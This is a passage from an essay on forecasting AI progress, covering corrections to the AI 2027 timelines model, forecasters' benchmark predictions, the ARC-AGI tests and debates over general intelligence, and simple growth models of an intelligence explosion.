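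The other argument is that later doublings should be easier because the skills they require carry over from one long task to another. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialised knowledge, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes planning, breaking a job into parts and noticing mistakes. titotal suspects that later doublings will be harder for language models, because the internet is full of tutorials for short jobs and has few complete records of long ones. Neither side has measured how hard successive doublings are.

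titotal also found outright errors. The model sped up every curve, even the one labelled exponential, to allow for AI's help with research. Run backwards, it implied that this help had raised the pace of research since 2022 by far more than the modellers themselves believed. The group traced the problem to a bug and paid titotal $500. Fixing the bug alone moved the median date for a superhuman coder back by nine months. With all the corrections that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, prompted, Lifland's median in the time-horizon version moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of arrival by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to about 30 per cent.

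The group calls corrections of this size normal in a young field, but they are very large. The predicted wait, counted from April 2025, almost doubled. *The practical value of flawed models* accepts titotal's technical points but defends using such models, and the AI Futures Project argues that the alternative is intuition alone. Anyone choosing a degree or a career has to assume something about the date, which justifies making a model but not placing much confidence in the year it gives.

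*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) cut the assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5, and moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August the group saw "huge weaknesses" in relying on time horizons, partly because it wasn't clear that any finite horizon meant full automation. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), they preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain above 1 was doubling every five months, and that full automation corresponded to a factor of 20. Growing the gain from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. The threshold is still a guess, but guesses for it vary much less than guesses for the time horizon needed, which ran from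 six weeks to ten years.

### How the scenario has scored

Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, have graded its dated predictions. Their *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found in February that measurable quantities were progressing at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. A July note raised this to about 75 per cent, and the August update put it at 70 to 90 per cent.

The scenario predicted a score of 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, but the best model scored 74.5 per cent. It predicted that OpenAI's annualised revenue would be $18 billion by the end of the year, and it was about $20 billion. It also predicted that AI companies would reach valuations of $500 billion in June, which OpenAI did in October.

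The overall grade depends on the averaging method. The authors first took the mean or median for each category of prediction, and got 58 to 66 per cent. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84 per cent, but seven of them concern computing power, which the authors consider less important. At 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, its 2027 events would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

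The scenario looked accurate on time horizons in February, when progress was at 1.04 times the expected pace. But its curve accelerates, so keeping up requires faster growth each month. According to the AI Futures Project's February grading, a typical path at the scenario's speed reaches an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. METR's November figure of 27 hours converts to roughly 5.4 hours at 80% success. That is 4.4 doublings from 15 minutes, while the path required 8.9. The conversion is rough and covers only public models, but the error would have to be very large to close a gap of more than four doublings.

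### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

Epoch AI's April 2026 study, which found a speed-up on three of its four measures, also shows how to choose between curves by testing them on later data. Epoch AI fitted eight curves, from a single straight line to a hyperbola, to the results available at an early date. It then checked how well each curve predicted the following months, added the next result, and repeated the process. It compared the curves mainly by their average error over six months.

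A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others, was the best predictor of the Epoch index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and a combined index of mathematics tests. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. On the WeirdML index, a single line for all models predicted best.

Two lines describe a change to a faster but steady pace. For time horizons, that means a switch from one exponential to a steeper one, which titotal had offered as one explanation for the recent speed-up. The result is therefore mild evidence against the ever-shortening doubling times in *AI 2027*. It is only mild because several accelerating curves predicted almost as well, and Epoch AI says it can't determine a precise growth rate. A six-month test also can't distinguish between curves that diverge after two or three years. The three measures that sped up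 all concentrate on mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers, so other kinds of work may not have sped up at all.

### Forecasts of benchmark scores

Forecasts of test scores can be checked quickly, so they provide most of the track record. In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt organised a contest in which professional forecasters predicted scores on several benchmarks. They greatly underestimated progress on MATH, where the best score rose from 6.9 per cent to 50 per cent by the middle of 2022.

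Forecasters did better in a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends. The survey asked 421 people around the start of 2025 to predict scores for the end of that year. The table gives the results from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* The starting scores include OpenAI's o3 where it had been tested.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
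|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. Some forecasters who guessed too high on SWE-bench reasoned that scores rise quickly once a benchmark reaches the steep part of its S-curve. On Cybench, some forecasters relied on a feeling that the test was hard instead of extrapolating its trend, and many thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores.

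The survey's respondents followed AI closely, and half of them expected machines to beat human workers at every task by 2030. Even so, they underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, and the total was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, but many also assumed that revenue would double or triple, and it grew almost fivefold.

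Other groups have mostly predicted slower progress than occurred. In the 2022 survey of AI researchers, Alexander counted nine milestones that machines reached earlier than the median forecast and none that they reached later. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10 per cent chance of being reached so soon. ChatGPT appeared three months after the survey and met five milestones that the researchers had placed four to ten years away.

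Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts over 18 months and found that superforecasters, people with outstanding records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own figures for a "continuation of trend" to the end of 2026 were also too low. Ajeya Cotra forecast that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026, which Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) marks as having probably failed within months. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project say in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that even the boldest of their August forecasts gave less than a 4 per cent chance to the AI-driven speed-up they inferred in November.

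Moving every date earlier would be the wrong way to correct for this. Most of these forecasts cover years in which progress sped up, so any forecast based on the previous pace would have come out too low. The 2016 survey erred equally often in both directions. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists that Muehlhauser describes, 59 per cent expected computers with adult human intelligence by 2022.

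### How quickly the uncertainty grows

Even a forecaster who is sure that growth is exponential has to estimate its rate, and any error in the rate compounds over time. Kwa and colleagues' confidence interval for the doubling time runs from 166 to 240 days, or 2.2 to 1.5 doublings a year. A forecast at the faster rate is 1.6 times the one at the slower rate after one year, about 10 times after five years, 110 times after ten, and 12,000 times after twenty.

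Extrapolating a curve predicts when a level will be reached more reliably than it predicts the level on a given date. A thousandfold rise takes ten doublings, which is 4.5 years at the faster rate and 6.6 at the slower. A millionfold rise takes twice as long, 9.1 or 13.1 years. The gap between the two estimates widens, but it stays the same proportion of the wait.

This still assumes that the rate never changes. If good and bad years occur at random around a fixed average, their effects partly cancel, and the typical error, measured in doublings, is about three times as large after ten years as after one. If every year instead brings a lasting change in the rate, each change affects all later years, and the error grows about twentyfold over the same period. AI has had changes that last at least a few years, such as the arrival of reasoning models. A range based only on how well a line fits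 past data leaves out such changes, so it will be too narrow for long forecasts.

### Two rules of thumb

People who don't trust any fitted curve often expect a trend to continue for about as long as it has lasted already. If we have no reason to think that today is a special moment in the trend's life, we can treat it as a random one. There is then an even chance that we are in the first half, with more time ahead than behind. More generally, the chance that the trend lasts at least another x times its present age is 1 / (1 + x). There is a quarter chance that it ends within another third of its present age, and a quarter chance that it continues for more than three times its present age.

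For time horizons, the answer depends on which trend we mean. Horizons have grown exponentially, at varying rates, since 2019, so the rule gives exponential growth an even chance of lasting until about 2034. The faster growth began only in 2024, so the rule gives it an even chance of lasting another three years and a one-in-four chance of ending within a year. Three more years of the faster growth would be about ten doublings, which would raise the horizon from 27 hours to about 14 work-years.

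Chess ratings had risen steadily for over two decades by 2007, and they slowed a little more than a decade later. Go programs had improved for three decades by 2013, and two years later AlphaGo broke the trend with much faster progress. Waymo's disengagement rate improved for several years and then got worse in 2021. These three famous cases can't test the rule, but they show that a trend can end with faster or slower progress, and the rule doesn't predict which. The rule also leaves out everything known about causes. The projected cost of the largest AI sites in the early 2030s, for example, is a better reason to expect a slowdown than the trend's age.

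The other rule is that every exponential ends. This is certainly true of anything that uses money, chips or electricity, and it is a good reason to distrust a line that runs for decades. But the rule doesn't show when growth will end. A sceptic could have cited it against METR's curve in March 2025, when the best models managed tasks of about an hour, and horizons have since grown to 27 hours. The rule is most useful when someone can name the limit and estimate how many doublings away it is. For example, growing a site's electricity use from one gigawatt to 190 takes fewer than eight doublings.

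## Whether progress on particular tasks measures general intelligence

A trend can continue for decades without measuring what people hope it measures. Computers' chess ratings rose for half a century, and for much of that time researchers expected this progress to lead to machines that think. Allen Newell, one of the two pioneers who predicted in 1958 that a computer would become chess champion, explained why in 1973. People who play chess reason, search, remember, plan, evaluate positions and learn in several different ways, so it seemed that a machine able to beat the champion would have to do all of that too.

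Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 by examining enormous numbers of positions, but it had little else on Newell's list. Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that neither the machine nor the knowledge of how to build it was much use beyond similar board games. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) note in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that chess had also led researchers in the 1960s to concentrate on searching deep trees of moves and neglect other problems.

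Newell's inference from chess skill to general intelligence holds for people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have used general abilities to learn it, and could use them to learn other things. The inference fails for a machine because its engineers can build the skill in directly, so it can play chess well without general intelligence.

### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI since the 1960s, objected to an argument that applies well beyond chess. It has three premises and a conclusion.

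1. An AI system now does some task better than any earlier system.
2. People need intelligence to do that task.
3. Every improvement on such tasks is a step along one path that ends in general intelligence.
4. So AI is closer to general intelligence than it was.

Dreyfus rejected the third premise. He called the mistake the "first-step fallacy", a term he took from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, and illustrated it with a comparison by his brother Stuart, an engineer. It was like saying that the first monkey to climb a tree had made progress towards a moon landing. The monkey is a few metres nearer the moon, and a chart of the greatest height any monkey has reached would rise as monkeys found taller trees, but nobody could use that chart to predict when a monkey would land on the moon.

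Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) revived the argument in describing the first of four fallacies that make people overconfident about AI. She found "first step", or a similar phrase, in descriptions of Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson, and GPT-3. Like Dreyfus, she thinks common sense is the obstacle that people keep failing to expect.

The argument shows that the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, but not that the conclusion is false. Mitchell's own examples have turned out differently from each other. Deep Blue led to little further progress. GPT-3 was an early member of the family of language models that now write software and prove theorems, so the people who called it a step towards general intelligence have a much better case today than in 2020. Forecasters need a way to tell these two kinds of step apart while they are happening.

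### Skill that practice can buy

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, proposed one in 2019. He separates skill, which is how well a system does a task, from intelligence, which is how efficiently it acquires new skills. A developer can "buy" almost any level of skill in two ways, by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying unlimited practice. A high score therefore says little about intelligence unless we know what went into it. Leaving out some weights, Chollet's formula for a system that reaches a set level of skill is

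intelligence = average over tasks of [generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)]

Generalisation difficulty is, roughly, how much the test situations differ from anything the system saw in training. Suppose two programs start with the same built-in knowledge and reach the same chess rating, one after 500 games and the other after 50 million. They are at the same point on a progress curve, but by Chollet's measure the first is far more intelligent.

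His extreme case is a program that stores a huge table of game situations, each with a good move, and handles a new situation by looking up the most similar one. With enough entries it can play any video game well, but it never gets better at coping with anything unfamiliar. A real example was OpenAI Five, which beat top human players at the team game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and when OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to win within days.

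Chollet defines intelligence as efficient learning. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that this is one sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people ordinarily mean by the word. A more practical difficulty for forecasting is that AI could take over a great deal of work while remaining a poor learner by his standard, if developers can train it in one skill after another. An employer who wants invoices processed doesn't care how much practice the software needed, and Chollet agrees that skill is the right thing to measure when the task itself is the goal. His measure matters most for work that nobody could prepare a system for, which includes much of what people expect a superintelligence to do.

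### The ARC tests

Chollet also built a test on these principles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. A rule might be to fill every closed shape with red. The puzzles require only basic notions such as objects, symmetry, and inside and outside, with no need for language or schooling. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising answers doesn't help. Official scores come from puzzles that developers can't see.

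ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with rules that take more steps to work out. People need about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 for the original. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaced puzzles with small games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what its few controls do, what counts as winning and how to get there, over at least six levels that build on one another. The score compares the number of actions the player takes on each level with the number people took when they first saw the game, so blind trial and error scores poorly even if it eventually succeeds.

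The table draws on *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), which introduced the games; *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026); *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize); and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | Competition winner | about 20% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | Top competition score | 53.5% |
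| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | Competition winner | 24% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2026 | Competition winner | 91.25% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Best general model | 0.51% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard set-up | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's memory features | 99.9% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, standard set-up | 81.2% |
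| ARC-AGI-3 | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's memory features | 100% |

ARC-AGI-1 is close to saturation as well, according to *PotARCin* (2026).

The two September scores belong to the same model. In the standard set-up, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write between moves. The other set-up also preserves its hidden reasoning and compresses long histories. In July, OpenAI had found that GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on these simple-looking games, although it had proved a longstanding conjecture in graph theory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the trouble to the model's losing track of what it had already worked out. Part of what looked like weak reasoning was therefore poor memory. A forecaster who plots one curve for "the model" has to decide which set-up to use, and in this case the choice changes the score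 by 37 points.

With its memory features on, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline is the median for people who finished the level, so it excludes everyone who gave up. Chollet's group, ARC Prize, had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games, but that gap has closed on the measure the group chose in advance.

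How well this measures intelligence is still disputed, partly because counting actions covers only experience inside the game and leaves out whatever a model practised beforehand. The Foundation believes that training had already undermined its two earlier tests. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the reasoning that worked, and can repeat this millions of times. Some of the skill shown on ARC came from practice, although the test was designed to prevent this. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, given bare grids of numbers with no mention of ARC, referred in its reasoning to the colours that ARC assigns to those numbers.

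Some progress on a benchmark can come from spending more money. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy on the ARC benchmark differed more than a thousandfold in efficiency, a difference that a chart of scores doesn't show.

High scores on these puzzles also may not indicate any broader ability. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that the tests may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. A result that Faisal mentions in passing supports this. A model with only 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards and trained from scratch, scored 35.69 per cent on the public ranking for ARC-AGI-2, well above the previous year's winner. That score does not mean the model is a third of the way to general intelligence. Scores also depend heavily on engineering. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2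 & 3 Agents*, credits a score of 87.22 on the same ranking to many separate design and training choices, so the score partly reflects the developer's intelligence.

The small model's results don't explain GPT-6 Astra's, though, because Astra is a general model that also writes code and answers questions about law. ARC Prize calls Astra's results meaningful progress towards generalisation but declines to call the model AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world mostly lacks. A fourth test, planned for early 2027, will require new ideas instead of the discovery of hidden rules.

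### What gets tested, and what the test is called

Most benchmark makers take far less care than ARC's over what their tests measure. Because developers run benchmarks repeatedly, benchmark makers prefer tasks that a program can score. Reinforcement learning also works best on these tasks. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, current reasoning models can automate a field when the underlying model knows enough about it and answers can be checked exactly. Benchmarks therefore contain too many of the tasks that are easiest to train on.

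Suppose software can check the results of half of all work, and AI does 90 per cent of that half well but only 30 per cent of the rest. AI then does 60 per cent of all work well, but it would score 87 per cent on a benchmark with 95 per cent of its tasks from the checkable half.

Such a benchmark misses the context that a task like writing an email requires. Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, asked why people still wrote their own emails when, according to METR's chart, AI could do hour-long tasks. A language model could write a good email, but it didn't know what the sender had said to the recipient over lunch, or which job offers the sender would consider. Ho also repeats a calculation by Tamay Besiroglu, who applied the idea of a time horizon to chess and estimated that machines of the early 1990s had horizons of hours or days. The conversion from chess ratings to hours is speculative,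 but it shows how much the time horizon depends on the task chosen.

A benchmark's name can mislead as much as its contents. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about "wishful mnemonics", such as calling part of a program UNDERSTAND when nobody had shown that it understood anything. Mitchell extends the complaint to tests. One of the best known in the late 2010s was the General Language Understanding Evaluation, or GLUE. Its harder successor, SuperGLUE, had eight tasks, all in English. Four involved answering questions, two asked whether one statement followed from another, one tested word meanings and one asked what a word such as "it" referred to. When Microsoft's model DeBERTa beat the human score in January 2021, the company called this "an important milestone toward general AI", although DeBERTa couldn't hold a conversation.

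Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability that people take it to measure. Raji and colleagues found that the makers of famous benchmarks had chosen the contents with little method. GLUE's creators informally asked colleagues for ideas, got 30, and dropped most for practical reasons such as licences and awkward formats. ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs behind the revival of neural networks, took its categories from a dictionary project built for other purposes. About 45 per cent of its pictures came from the United States and about 1 per cent from China.

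Raji and colleagues go further, arguing that no data set can measure general ability. They compare the attempt to a museum in a Sesame Street book that claims to contain everything in the whole wide world but has a last door, marked "Everything Else", that leads outside.

Progress on particular tasks could measure general intelligence if the tasks were a fair sample of all those that require intelligence, just as a poll of a thousand people can measure a country's opinion. But nobody has a list of all such tasks to sample from, so test makers use the tasks that are available. Intelligence tests for people have the same problem, which psychologists partly address by checking whether scores predict something else, such as success at school. Researchers can similarly check whether an AI's benchmark score predicts its performance on work that was not part of the benchmark. METR made an early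 attempt by comparing its tasks with real software projects, but few other benchmarks have been checked this way.

### Abilities that have no curve yet

Erdil accepts that past scores are a decent guide to the pace of progress on tasks AI can already do at some minimal level. But when AI can't do a task at all, there is no curve to extend, and he worries that people tend to assume the next tasks AI learns to do will resemble the last ones.

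Accounts of which tasks suit AI have repeatedly been wrong. In 2013 the economists Frey and Osborne expected computers to do well wherever a programmer could spell out the procedure in advance. Neural networks then learned to do tasks for which no programmer could do this. Other economists later described AI as a machine for making predictions, which fitted the systems of 2012 to 2019 but not the ones that write essays and draw pictures. A 2016 table of what AI could do at the time, by the researcher Andrew Ng, did not include programming, mathematics or image generation.

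Erdil mainly criticises Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate of AI's effect on the economy. The estimate starts from studies suggesting that language models could affect 20 per cent of tasks and that automating 23 per cent of those would be profitable, which leaves 4.6 per cent of tasks. If costs on those tasks fall by 15 per cent, output per unit of input rises by about 0.8 per cent over ten years, close to the 0.7 that Acemoglu published. Erdil thinks this is reasonable for a cheaper and better version of 2024's language models. He doubts that it describes the AI of 2034, whose value should come mostly from tasks that the earlier models couldn't do.

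ARC-AGI-3 has since become a good example of his point. A straight line through the scores from March and July 2026 would have reached 100 per cent in about 2030, but a general model reached that score in September with its memory features on.

Erdil's alternative also produces dates, but they are less reliable. Evolution needed at most about 10^45 operations to find the brain's learning method, and AI developers had used perhaps 10^30 in total. If the amount needed is equally likely to be any power of ten in between, a thousandfold increase by 2030 would cover three of the fifteen powers, giving a 20 per cent chance of reaching the amount needed by then. Erdil halves that to be cautious, then says the true figure should be higher because extra computing can make up for a worse method. The estimate depends almost entirely on the assumption that each power of ten is equally likely.

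The method did better at predicting which tasks could be automated. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to refine sight and movement but very little time to refine scientific reasoning, so Erdil expected scientific reasoning to be easier to automate than it looked. He wrote this in March 2025, disagreeing with a well-known study that treated scientific skill as protection against automation by language models. The proofs of 2026 support his prediction, at least in mathematics.

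### One method, many games

The oldest reply to the objection that AI is narrow is that it stopped being narrow soon after AlphaGo. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. Two years later, MuZero learned the same three games and 57 Atari games without being given the rules, so a single method had replaced decades of separate work on each game.

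DeepMind used the same general method to train a separate network for each game, and a network that had mastered chess could not play Go. In Chollet's terms, the researchers' method had some generality, but each trained network had almost none. He also said in 2019 that he knew of no use for AlphaZero outside board games. Three years later DeepMind adapted it to find faster ways of multiplying matrices, but each new use still needed a team to turn the problem into a game.

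*Thoughts on short timelines*, written in late 2018, put the chance of AGI within ten years at 1 to 2 per cent at most, partly because no system could learn one game and then play many others well. That is a better test of general intelligence, and neither AlphaZero nor MuZero passed it. A model that works out dozens of unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people comes very close to passing, although it has trained on vastly more than one game. The ten years end in late 2028, and 1 to 2 per cent now looks much too low.

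### Do the scores share a cause?

Early in the twentieth century, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one kind of mental test tended to do well on others. He proposed that a single factor, which he called g, affects performance on all of them. Scores on AI benchmarks also rise together, and the Epoch Capabilities Index relies on this to give each model a single score. If one underlying ability drives all the scores, progress on any good benchmark reflects progress in general ability.

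But psychologists find g by comparing people at one time, while AI scores mostly come from models released at different times. Any two things that grow over time will correlate with each other. In the made-up example below, both scores gain about ten points a year.

| Year | Score on test A | Score on test B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 8 |
| 2 | 18 | 22 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 |
| 4 | 38 | 42 |
| 5 | 52 | 48 |

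The correlation between scores on tests A and B is 0.97, but whenever a model is above the trend on test A, it is below the trend on test B by the same amount. The only sign of a shared ability here is that later models do better on both tests. To find stronger evidence, a researcher would have to compare models of the same date and size and see whether those unusually good at mathematics are also unusually good at, say, editing.

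In the spring of 2026, the common factor failed to predict how models would perform on a new kind of task. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that two of the best models in the world scored 0.43 and 0.18 per cent on games that ordinary people can finish. Their programming results did not predict this. The gap then closed in less than six months, which suggests that abilities are connected, but more loosely. Developers can quickly improve a weak ability once they notice it, and a better underlying model makes that easier. High scores on other tasks may not show that a model can do a new one, but they make it more likely that a successor soon will.

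Even a real common factor would have limits. Chollet compares this factor, g, to physical fitness. Good runners also tend to be good swimmers, so fitness is a real and useful notion, but even the fittest person can't breathe under water. People easily find nearly the shortest route through a few points on a map, but they do worse than a very simple rule when asked for the longest route. Human intelligence covers the tasks that people care about, and general intelligence, as Chollet uses the term, is a matter of degree within that range, with no particular score at which it begins.

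### Theorems and paid work

The most persuasive reply to the sceptics is what general models now do outside benchmarks. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. The conjecture had been open since 1859, so the model could not have memorised a solution. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that audits of benchmarks seriously weaken the evidence for general ability. Such audits can show that a model had already seen the test questions, but they can't explain away a proof that no one had found before. The essay also holds that AGI is impossible because mathematics can't adequately model the kind of system a machine would have to imitate. If so, the curves will stop somewhere, but forecasters can't use the claim to work out where.

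However, a proof is evidence of depth more than breadth, and mathematics is the best example of a field in which software can check the answers. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is better evidence of breadth. They gave AI agents real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and people judged whether each result was at least as good as the professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2.

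One narrow skill can't explain a rise like that, which took only 13 months. But freelance projects are a sample of work that favours AI. Someone has already separated each job from the work around it, written a description and attached the files, so the task comes with the context that Ho found missing from email. The projects can also all be done on a computer, whereas only about 35 per cent of tasks in the American economy can be done remotely, by one measure that Ho cites.

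GPT-6 Astra, the first model to pass the human baseline on ARC-AGI-3, scored about 21 per cent on the same index, half the score of Claude Fable 5.2. On the day the ARC result came out, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it impressive and predicted that the model would struggle with open-ended tasks in the real world (Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*). The two results roughly match his prediction, since the model learns new games faster than people but fails at four out of five paid projects.

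### Objections that outlived the single-task system

Dreyfus's analogy of a monkey climbing a tree to reach the moon fit Deep Blue and each network that AlphaZero trained. No improvement to them would have produced a program that could write a letter. The analogy fits general models badly, because the same model does mathematics, plays games and does paid work, and its successors have improved at all three. People who still use the argument should say which ability they think further improvement can't reach. Mitchell's answer in 2021 was common sense. That answer is harder to defend for models that can work out the purpose of an unfamiliar game unaided, though a game with fixed rules tests only a small part of common sense.

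Chollet's argument that training can produce skill at a task without general intelligence still holds, but in a weaker form. General models do adapt to new tasks, which he doubted the systems of 2019 could do. But they remain strongest where developers could supply practice and automatic grading, so a steep progress curve in programming may partly reflect how much practice the models received. The objections of Raji and colleagues still apply fully, because a badly chosen test remains unrepresentative even when models become more capable.

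Uneven ability across tasks is the biggest problem for forecasts, because most jobs are chains of different tasks. Suppose a job has five steps that must all go right, and an AI system succeeds at four of them 99 per cent of the time and at the fifth 40 per cent of the time. It finishes the job 38 per cent of the time, and perfecting the first four steps would raise that only to 40 per cent. On a benchmark built from those four steps, the system would score at the human level, and a curve drawn from its scores would imply that AI could already do the job. When AI can actually do the job depends on the fifth step, which often has no benchmark.

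## From human-level performance to superintelligence

In 1965 I. J. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, the machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Ed Felten quotes the passage in CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* and credits Vernor Vinge with first calling the event a singularity, the mathematical term for a point where a growth rate becomes infinite.

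Good's argument adds feedback to a simple trend. Chess programs improved for half a century, but no chess program ever wrote a stronger one. The improvement came from people and faster hardware, and the programs' strength did not affect how fast they improved. Once AI systems do AI research, their ability affects the rate of progress, and a trend fitted to the years when people did the research may underestimate later progress. The size of the underestimate depends on how strongly the rate of progress responds to the systems' ability.

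### Three strengths of feedback

Let I be intelligence on some agreed scale and t be time in years. The rate of growth, dI/dt, could be proportional to log(I), to I, or to a higher power such as I². The table shows the growth of a machine that starts at 10 and at first gains 1 unit a year. Without feedback, it keeps gaining 1 unit a year.

| Year | No feedback | Proportional to log(I) | Proportional to I | Proportional to I² |
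|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 15 | 15.5 | 16.5 | 20 |
| 9 | 19 | 20.5 | 24.6 | 100 |
| 20 | 30 | 36.4 | 73.9 | infinite since year 10 |
| 50 | 60 | 89.8 | 1,484 | infinite since year 10 |

In another post for CITP, Felten based the logarithmic case on chess, where ratings had risen in a straight line while computing power and algorithms improved exponentially. If designing machines follows the same pattern, a tenfold increase in the designer's intelligence adds only a fixed amount to the speed of progress, and intelligence after T years is roughly proportional to T × log(T). In the table, this feedback adds about 60 per cent to the gain over fifty years. Felten couldn't show that design works like chess, but he found it very plausible and thought the possibility was enough to cast doubt on Good's "unquestionably".

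Exponential growth need not be explosive. A savings account that pays 1 per cent interest grows exponentially. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, calculates that intelligence growing by 2 per cent a year would take almost 350 years to rise a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would still take twenty years.

When the rate is proportional to I^p and p is greater than 1, intelligence becomes infinite after

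1 / ((p − 1) × g)

years, where g is the proportional growth rate at the start. With g at 10 per cent, that takes 10 years if p is 2, 20 years if p is 1.5 and 100 years if p is 1.1. No real quantity becomes infinite, so some limit that the equation leaves out has to take over first, but growth could be enormous by then. In a model by Nick Bostrom that Thorstad describes, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, rises a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18.

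Felten wrote that virtually nothing in nature or human affairs grows faster than exponentially. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, disagreed in a comment on the post. The human population's annual growth rate rose from 0.001 per cent to 0.01, then 0.1, then 1, and almost every measure of human output sped up in a similar way over the long run. But population growth did not keep accelerating. A 1960 model that extended the population curve had it becoming infinite by 2026, whereas the United Nations' 2019 projection, which Thorstad cites, has the population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

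The choice of scale matters less here than it did for Elo and the alternatives to it. A logarithmic scale turns exponential growth into a straight line, but if intelligence becomes infinite on a certain date, its logarithm becomes infinite on the same date.

Doubling times would distinguish the three cases, since they eventually lengthen in the logarithmic case, stay the same in the exponential case and shrink in the third. But they have to be measured over a period in which nothing else changed. If a company's computing power and staff grow exponentially, its AI can improve exponentially without any feedback, and a sudden rise in spending looks the same as stronger feedback. A forecaster therefore needs to know how much improvements in AI speed up progress when the supply of computing power stays fixed.

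### Returns to research effort

Forecasters often express this as r, the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort behind it doubles. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers, so research goes twice as fast. But each doubling of efficiency needs 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the last, so it takes 2^(1/r) / 2 times as long.

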